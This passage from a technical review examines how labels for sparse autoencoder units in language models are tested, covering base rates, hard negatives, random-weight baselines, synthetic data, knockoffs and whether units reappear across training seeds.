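EleutherAI found that the judge itself was very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages. Its fuzzing test had 50 correctly marked passages and 20 wrongly marked ones, so a judge that approved everything would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, which would be 50% for that judge.

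### Rare units and balanced tests

Suppose a unit fires on 1 passage in 1,000. A judge who goes by the label accepts 90% of the passages on which the unit fires and, wrongly, 10% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of both, the label scores 90%. In 100,000 passages of ordinary text, the judge's answers would look like this:

| | Unit fires | Unit is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 |
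| Judge rejects | 10 | 89,910 | 89,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The unit fires on only 90 of the 10,080 passages that fit the label, or 0.9%. In general, if the unit fires on a share $p$ of all passages, and the judge accepts a share $r$ of the firing passages and a share $q$ of the silent ones, then

$$P(\text{fires} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,q}$$

For the unit in the example to fire on even 50% of the passages that fit its label, $q$ would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09%. Twenty random passages are too few to measure a rate that low. If $q$ were 1%, the judge would make no mistakes on the twenty passages in about 82% of such tests, yet the unit would fire on only 8% of the passages that fit the label. Many SAE units, including most in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, fire much less often than this one.

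The label is much better at describing the passages on which the unit fires, since it fits 90% of them. But it is a poor guide to when the unit will fire, because the unit does not fire on almost any given passage about the label's topic. The claim that a unit fires on "all and only" texts about a concept requires both that the label fit the passages on which the unit fires and that the unit fire on the passages the label fits.

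*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows how the same problem affects simulation. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but a test can reveal this only if it includes a passage with "2001". If 1 in 10,000 passages does, a test with five random passages has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one.

The paper also measured both kinds of error on 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 had written their labels, and each label had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Only about 1,700 of some 300,000 neurons had labels that scored this high. For each label, a language model listed twenty words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fires, and the language model judged whether these words fit the label.

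On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels (precision), and the labels fit 50% of the words on which the neurons fired (recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when both are perfect, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with neurons at random scored 0, so the GPT-4 labels carried some information. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher simulation scores didn't have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), but the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a strong correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

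These results date from 2023 and concern single neurons in an old model. Paulo and colleagues later found SAE units much easier to label than neurons, so the error rates don't apply to SAEs. Rare counterexamples are still a problem for SAE labels, because the problem comes from how researchers choose the test passages.

### What the strongest examples have in common

A label can be wrong from the start if it describes only the passages that activate a unit most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the classic example, neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated this neuron asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of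 pockets and bags. A researcher who saw only one of these lists could have written a plausible label that missed the other two patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions in BERT's activation space. For each, they took the ten most strongly activating sentences from one of four text collections. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both people found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random selections. Across the four collections, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

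Random directions did as well as neurons because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together, and nearby sentences often share a topic. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest sentences change with the collection. BERT is old, and the study used activations for whole sentences, so its percentages are weak evidence about SAE units. Its advice to test a label on several text collections applies to any unit.

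Showing the labelling model a wider range of examples also helps. EleutherAI compared labels written from the ten to forty passages that activate a unit most strongly with labels written from random samples of all the passages that activate it. For SAE units from GPT-2, the labels written from random samples scored higher in both detection and fuzzing.

### Units that miss and units that overreach

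Most of these tests start from a label, so a poor result may be due to either the label or the unit. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested units without using labels. They gave a language model fifteen short excerpts on which a unit fires and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The unit's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. They applied this test to an SAE with about a million units, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

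Most units did well, but 82 of the 1,347 units whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were good imitations, the researchers mixed texts that had failed to activate a unit with genuine examples and asked people to rate them blind. The raters found 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the genuine ones indistinguishable from the unit's own examples. So these units did fail to fire on text that looks just like the text that activates them.

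By this measure, about 94% of the well-labelled units fire on more than half of the text that resembles their examples, which is far better than the 0.9% in the base-rate example. The figure is higher because the new texts closely imitated the excerpts, whereas a short label covers much more text. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automated label to the request made the new texts *less* likely to activate the unit. They think the labels were sometimes too general. Their sample also favours simple units that fire fairly often, because it left out units with fewer than fifteen examples in two million tokens and units that often stopped firing when an excerpt was cut short. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 units they drew remained. On average, larger dictionaries had less sensitive units.

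A unit can also fire on things its label doesn't mention. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined SAE units from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B whose labels were written by a language model. A unit labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", and so also on "coffin". One labelled as about Morocco fires on other words that contain "mor". A third, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fires on text about a photographer setting a camera's exposure.

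Other labels did predict when their features fire. A different coffee unit, from an earlier layer, fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. It was most active on sentences about drinking cappuccino and least active on sentences about physics, though it missed terms such as "ristretto" and "portafilter". Units for expressions of regret and for conditional phrases such as "would have" also behaved as their labels predict. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so these cases show which errors occur but not how often. Coffee presumably comes up far more often than coffins in ordinary text. The few dozen excerpts from which a model writes a label may therefore not mention coffins, and the excerpts a judge uses to score the label may not either.

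"Tokens that begin with 'coff'" would have been an accurate label, so the labelling was at fault there. Other units may have no accurate short label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual tool that helps people tell these cases apart. Three researchers with experience in interpretability used it to sort all 16,384 units of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. For each unit, they could see passages that activate it, labels from three language models and the labels' scores. Each researcher sorted 85 to 106 units by hand into the tool's final categories, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

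Between 45 and 51% of the units ended up well explained, depending on the researcher. Another 43 to 46% had no recognisable pattern in the passages that activate them, and these made up most of the failures. Less often, there was a visible pattern that the label didn't describe. If this is right, better labelling would help with only a minority of the failures, and researchers would have to improve the SAE to fix the rest.

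The percentages are rough. One of the study's authors, with help from a language model, re-examined the 233 units that at least one researcher had sorted by hand. The classifiers' decisions agreed poorly with this second opinion, and even the combined judgement of all three researchers reached an average F1 score of only 0.62 over the five categories. In the same check, a rule that used only the automated scores passed 58% of the patternless units as well explained. The rule's cutoff was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a stricter rule would presumably catch more patternless units but also reject more good labels.

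In one of the failures Kim and colleagues describe, a unit fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", on which another unit fired instead. Each unit looked coherent by itself, and one of the researchers noticed the gap only when reading the two lists of examples side by side.

### One label for many units

A label that fits one unit well may also fit many others equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted repeated labels in a public collection of 722 SAE units from Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia 70M, all labelled by human experts. The collection had only 235 different labels, and 82% of the units shared theirs with at least one other unit. "Plural nouns" alone appeared on 101 units. Picking out one of 722 units takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information.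 The label supplies about 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven units.

Detection scores can't reflect this, because each one compares a label with a single unit. If "plural nouns" predicts the activations of 101 units, all of them get high scores. Under the strict "all and only" reading, however, one label can't be true of two units that fire on different texts. The experts' notes show that some of the 101 do differ. One fires mainly in algebra and another mainly in scientific text.

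The problem is probably less common than McCann's numbers suggest. Many units in the collection concern singular and plural, so repeated labels are unsurprising. McCann acknowledges that some labels may also repeat because the network carries the same information through several layers. He expects labels written by language models to repeat even more often but didn't test this. Exact repeats may be less common among machine-written labels, because these are often longer than the human labels, which average three words. The label about exposure to hazards is an example. However, labels that differ only in wording could hide the same problem.

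McCann proposes a test for discriminant validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense, though he doesn't use the term. For each unit, researchers would find the units that most often fire on the same texts. They would then collect texts on which only one unit of a pair fires, and ask the judge to tell the two units' texts apart using only the label. A label that fits both units equally well would score about 0.5, even if it did well in detection. McCann hasn't yet run this test, which he estimates would need about 32 times as many calls to the judge as detection.

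Such texts are hard negatives, passages that resemble those the unit fires on but on which it does not fire. EleutherAI had tried a similar idea in 2024, using units with similar directions, but treated its results as preliminary because such units often fire on the same text. McCann also describes a 2025 method by Ma and colleagues that uses passages with similar meanings on which the unit does not fire, and so penalises labels that are too broad. For the "stop" unit, a hard negative would be "the bus stop", which a judge with the broad label would wrongly expect the unit to fire on. A few hard negatives can reveal an error that would take thousands of random passages to find.

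### Comparison with human annotations

People have already annotated many images with what they show, which provides a standard that doesn't depend on a language model's labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs annotated for colours, shapes and markings, and everyday scenes annotated for objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each annotated attribute, such as a striped belly, they looked for the unit whose firing best matched the annotation.

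Combinations of up to three units matched the annotations better than the best single unit did, because one unit might respond to stripes and another to bellies. Even these combinations did much worse than linear probes trained on the annotations, so the models' activations contain information about the attributes that no small group of units captures. *From Isolation to Entanglement*, a 2026 paper that also starts from known concepts, similarly reports that each concept is spread over many features, even though a feature usually responds to only one concept.

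Even a good match may be accidental. If most striped birds in a collection sit on branches, a unit that fires on branches will match "striped". Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain belly and then with a striped one. If the matched units track stripes, they should fire only on the striped version.

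For one common type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their matched units responded less reliably to the edits. With more units to choose from, there is a greater chance of finding one that fires on the right pictures because of something other than the annotated attribute. The researchers changed the input and did not intervene on the units, so this is still a test of the descriptive claim. It is stricter than correlation because they held nearly everything else in the input fixed.

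### What a high score supports

A detection score of 90% is good evidence that a judge who knows the label can tell passages on which the unit fires from silent passages like those in the test. That is enough for searching a dictionary for units worth a closer look. To say that the unit fires on coffee, researchers also need to know how rarely it fires and how often the label fits similar passages on which it doesn't fire, and they need to test the label on text from more than one source.

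Even then, the score would depend on which model does the judging, as EleutherAI found. McCann cites work in which labels for SAEs trained on networks with random weights scored about as well as labels for SAEs trained on trained networks. Labels that describe inputs also suit some units poorly, such as the one for words about reputation, which has a simpler description in terms of its effect on the output.

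## Would the same evidence appear if there were nothing to find?

A high label score is weak evidence about what a network has learned if an untrained network would produce the same score. Researchers check this with a null baseline, a comparison in which what they are looking for cannot be present. Without one, they may mistake chance or the structure of the text for something the network has learned.

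Dictionaries are so large that some units can match a concept by chance. Suppose that 32,000 units fire or stay silent at random, like tossed coins, and a researcher with ten favourable and ten unfavourable film reviews looks for a unit that fires only on the favourable ones. Each unit has about a 0.13% chance of matching the labels on at least 17 of the 20 reviews, so about 41 units will do so. With 200 reviews, practically no unit would match 85% of the labels by luck, so using more text solves this problem.

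Collecting more text doesn't rule out a correlation that comes from structure in the input. Suppose a network scrambles its input at random but always scrambles the word "dreadful" in the same way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on this network can have a unit that fires on "dreadful". The unit will keep correlating with unfavourable reviews however many reviews the researcher collects, even though the network has learned nothing about films or opinions.

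### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who train probes met this problem before SAEs became a common tool for interpreting language models. A probe trained to label parts of speech may read them from the activations, or it may recognise the word "dog" and memorise that it is a noun. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slightly better result on the real task is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

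*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control-task assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. A random tag still depends on the word it is assigned to, and activations usually carry information about which word that is. A control task therefore rules out one specific alternative explanation, and researchers have to choose the task to fit their case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that could have scored well merely by detecting an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. Its control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

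### Networks with random weights

For SAEs, an obvious baseline is a network that nobody has trained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on activations from several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
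- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weights in that part of the network;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors by which the model represents each token at its input;
- a noise control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word looks different each time.

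A language model labelled 100 units from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations with broadly similar accuracy for trained and randomised models. Repeating some of the experiments with ten times as much SAE training text gave similar results.

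Small models did score better when trained. Randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

The units themselves also differed. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one unit fired on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical equipment or shoes. A unit in a randomised version fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. Heap and colleagues measured this dependence on single tokens by entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a unit's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

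$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A unit that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the randomised models it mostly stayed lower, and higher-entropy units tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had units that responded to many different tokens and still had labels that predicted their activations well. An average label score doesn't show this difference, because units that respond to one word are easy to label.

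Random weights preserve much of the structure in a network's input. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, multiplying it by a random matrix $M$ gives $x_1MW_1 + x_2MW_2$. This changes the directions but keeps their strengths, so an SAE can look for the new directions instead. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that a random network with such steps may make its input look sparser, even when that input is pure noise. They leave open which effect explains the results for whole language models.

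A unit labelled "trainers" in a random network fires on "trainers", so the label describes it correctly. Its score doesn't show that training created the unit or that the network uses it. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they tested only one family of models with one labelling procedure. They also mention an earlier study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to single tokens the way many ideas in language do.

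*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high label scores for a randomised GPT-2. The SAE units found in that model did not reappear when the researchers trained the SAE again, so repeated training can reveal a difference between trained and randomised models that label scores don't show.

### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time, with varying strengths. They then trained four common types of SAE on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units.

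One measure of success was explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 if the SAE rebuilds every activation $x$ perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average activation. To measure recovery, the researchers found the unit whose direction was most similar to each true feature's. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

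In the simpler version of the test, all features were equally common. Three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a unit with a similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK uses exactly 20 units for every activation, whereas BatchTopK only has to average 20. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

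In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With the probabilities used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can miss most of the features and still rebuild a typical activation fairly well.

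These results show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary, much as a perfect fit to test correlations doesn't determine the rotation of psychological factors. They are weaker evidence about how often SAEs fail on real networks. Heap and colleagues ran a similar test with 512 features in 256 dimensions, or 2 features per dimension instead of 32, and an SAE could recover nearly all of them if the sparsity penalty was right. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 because practical dictionaries have that many features per activation dimension, but nobody knows how many features a real network stores.

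The features in the synthetic data were also independent, unlike topics in text, where a mention of a goalkeeper makes a mention of a penalty more likely. Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to make recovery harder. They repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 between the true features and their closest units, depending on the number of active units. The other types reached between 0.31 and 0.50 while explaining 77 to 89% of the variance.

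### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and disabled part of the SAE's training. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Every unit keeps a random direction throughout training, while the encoder learns when to fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and may move, but only as long as their cosine similarity with the starting direction is at least 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The encoder learns freely.
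- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide which inputs activate a unit stay random, and training adjusts only the unit's threshold and direction.

They first compared detection scores, using 50 passages that activate each unit and 50 that don't. Labels were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen decoder. A soft-frozen unit can still learn when to fire, which is all the label score measures. The baselines' units got labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the units scored above 70%. Each of these units is effectively a random direction with a threshold, much like the random directions in BERT for which Bolukbasi and colleagues' readers found plausible patterns.

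Sparse probing tests whether a single unit can identify a concept such as a favourable review. The researchers pick the unit whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then predict the concept from that unit alone. In causal editing, they replace some unit activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and preserving the others.

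These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE with 73,728 units on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues give baseline scores of 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing, and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.90, 0.72, and 0.72 for the trained SAE. The summary uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three. The baseline scores for interpretability (0.88 in the detailed results) and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the score for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder.

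Some of the causal editing scores are also less impressive than they look, because an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. It fails on the fact that should change and succeeds on the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better. In Llama 3 8B, training failed completely for one baseline, which explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at sparse probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The test hardly separates a working SAE from a useless one on that model, so similar scores there are little evidence of how good the baselines are.

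Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than a baseline in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the cases without a significant difference don't show that the two are equal. Overall, it is more accurate to say that the baselines come "close" to fully trained SAEs than that they "match" them.

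The soft-frozen decoder came closest, and how much that matters depends on how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of its 73,728 units can reach a given feature's direction is below $10^{-315}$. But a unit can move towards that direction without reaching it. Let $r$ be the random starting direction and $f$ a feature at right angles to it. The direction $d = 0.8r + 0.6f$ stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the features.

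Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. When they required a similarity of 0.95, a unit could reach only about 0.31 with such a feature. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. These two measures therefore seem to depend little on where the directions point, though none of the soft-frozen versions is completely random.

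The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version drops this conclusion and describes the findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. The experiments support the revised conclusion better. A baseline that scores nearly as well as a trained SAE shows that the test is weak, but the SAE may still have learned something the test doesn't measure.

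Chanin (2026) audited a widely used set of SAE tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against two of them, neither of which Korznikov and colleagues had used. Some tests clearly separate real results from their baseline. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines whether the effect of ablating a unit carries over to the matching unit in a separately trained SAE. Between 54 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, depending on the setting, and none of 4,608 randomly matched pairs did. Both kinds of pair came from fully trained SAEs, so this baseline shows that the matching matters, but not how much the learned directions contribute.

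### Decoy units and false discoveries

A researcher who searches a trained SAE for all the units related to sentiment can again select some by chance. If 32,000 unrelated units each have a 5% probability of passing a test, about 1,600 will pass. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. One way to deal with it is to control the false discovery rate, which is the share of selected units that are false finds, averaged over many repetitions of the study.

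*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares the real units with knockoffs, which are artificial decoys. Each decoy has the same pattern of correlations with the other units as the unit it imitates, but Enkhbayar generates it without looking at the sentiment labels. Shuffling a unit's activations would not be enough, because a useless unit that often fires together with a useful one will correlate with sentiment. A shuffled copy would lose that correlation and make the useless unit look good by comparison.

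Enkhbayar took 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active of the 32,768 units in an SAE for Pythia 70M. He trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of each sentence from the 512 units and their 512 decoys together. If the classifier gives unit $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its decoy the weight $\tilde{\beta}_j$, the unit's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

For a unit that adds nothing, the classifier is as likely to prefer the decoy as the unit, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. For a target rate $q$, the method selects all units with a score of at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

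$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the cutoff was 0.158, and 129 units passed. By the formula, at most 11 units scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee applies to the average over repeated studies, so it doesn't establish Enkhbayar's suggestion that at most 10% of these 129 units are false finds. It also requires decoys that imitate the units accurately. Enkhbayar generated them as if the activations followed a bell curve, but SAE activations are never negative and are usually zero for most units. It is unclear how far this weakens the guarantee.

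He also concludes that the other 75% of the 512 units are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. The method tests whether a unit helps to predict sentiment when the classifier already has the other units. If two units both fire on "dreadful", either may fail the test because the other makes it redundant. A unit may also miss the cutoff because its effect is too small to detect in 4,096 sentences, or because it relates to something other than sentiment. He didn't test the 32,256 less active units.

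A unit that passes the test is probably associated with sentiment, but Enkhbayar acknowledges that this doesn't make it a cause of the model's output. Passing also doesn't mean that training produced the association. A unit that fires on "dreadful" in a network with random weights could pass too, because the word helps predict which reviews are unfavourable.

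## Does a second attempt find the same features?

Every SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Training an SAE twice on the same activations with different seeds produces two dictionaries. If one has a unit labelled "deception" and the other has nothing like it, the label may still predict when that unit fires, but it is harder to claim that the network itself has a deception feature.

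### Matching two dictionaries

The order of units in a dictionary is arbitrary, so unit 3450 in one has no special relation to unit 3450 in another. Researchers have to pair the units by the cosine similarity of their directions. Suppose the first dictionary has units A1 and A2, the second has B1 and B2, and the similarities are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

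If each unit in the first dictionary gets its nearest neighbour, both A1 and A2 go to B1. The average similarity is 0.85, although nothing has been paired with B2. A one-to-one assignment avoids this. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives an average of 0.5, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.7, so the second assignment is better. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best assignment for thousands of units. The resulting average is the mean correlation coefficient:

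$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\sigma}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_{\sigma(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\sigma(i)}\|}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the directions in the two dictionaries, and $\sigma$ ranges over all the ways to pair them one to one.

An average similarity can hide large differences between pairs. If half the pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the mean is 0.80. Many studies therefore count the pairs above a cutoff, usually 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Chance would almost never produce a pair above this cutoff. In a space of 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature typically has a similarity of only about 0.15.

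### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the units of the two SAEs twice, once by their decoder directions and once by the encoder weights that determine when a unit fires. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the units were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the units in an SAE had no partner in any of the other eight.

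Units without a partner had lower label scores on average, but some had good labels. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 in detection. The unit assigned to it in the second SAE fired on fragments inside longer words, and their similarity was about 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have had no sign that the first unit existed.

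Agreement can also be an artefact of how the SAEs were trained. Another group had matched units between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a published collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect that the good matches depend on that shared seed.

### Can training choices raise agreement?

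Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They report a mean correlation of about 0.80 between TopK SAEs with different seeds, and want researchers to publish this number alongside reconstruction and sparsity. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), the SAEs had 16,384 units and came from a layer of Pythia 160M, and the researchers tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement. The 0.80 is therefore closer to the best achievable result than to what ordinary training runs would give.

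Agreement depended strongly on how often a unit fired. The 127 units that fired least often had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the 33 that fired most often averaged 0.96. Partners with similar directions also tended to get similar labels. A language model rated how alike each pair's labels were from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a direction similarity above 0.58, which were about 83% of all pairs, and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

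*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* followed individual units across 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most units were near one extreme or the other, reappearing in nearly every run or in almost none. The paper also compared types of SAE with similar numbers of active units:

| SAE type | Active units per token | Explained variance | Units found in at most 5% of other runs | Units found in at least 95% of other runs |
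|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |

In this table, the type with the most stable units rebuilds the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. Part of the reason may be that many units in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE rarely fired, which pulled its average down. It is hard to say which type is most reliable until someone compares them under the same settings and with the same score.

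Training on more text helps, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of units that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. These percentages may be too high because the SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched unit has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

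Even with much longer training, some units almost never reappear in a second attempt. In *Unstable Features*, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Splitting and absorption

Researchers also have to choose how many units a dictionary has. In a larger dictionary, several narrower units often replace a single unit from a smaller one, which is called splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three units replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for encoded text. Splitting need not make any label wrong, since "base64" accurately describes the original unit and "digits in base64" accurately describes one of its replacements.

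Absorption does more damage to labels. It happens when a specific unit takes over some cases of a general one, so the general unit does not activate on them. Paulo and Belrose mention an example from earlier work, in which a dictionary has one unit for words that start with L and another for the token "lion".

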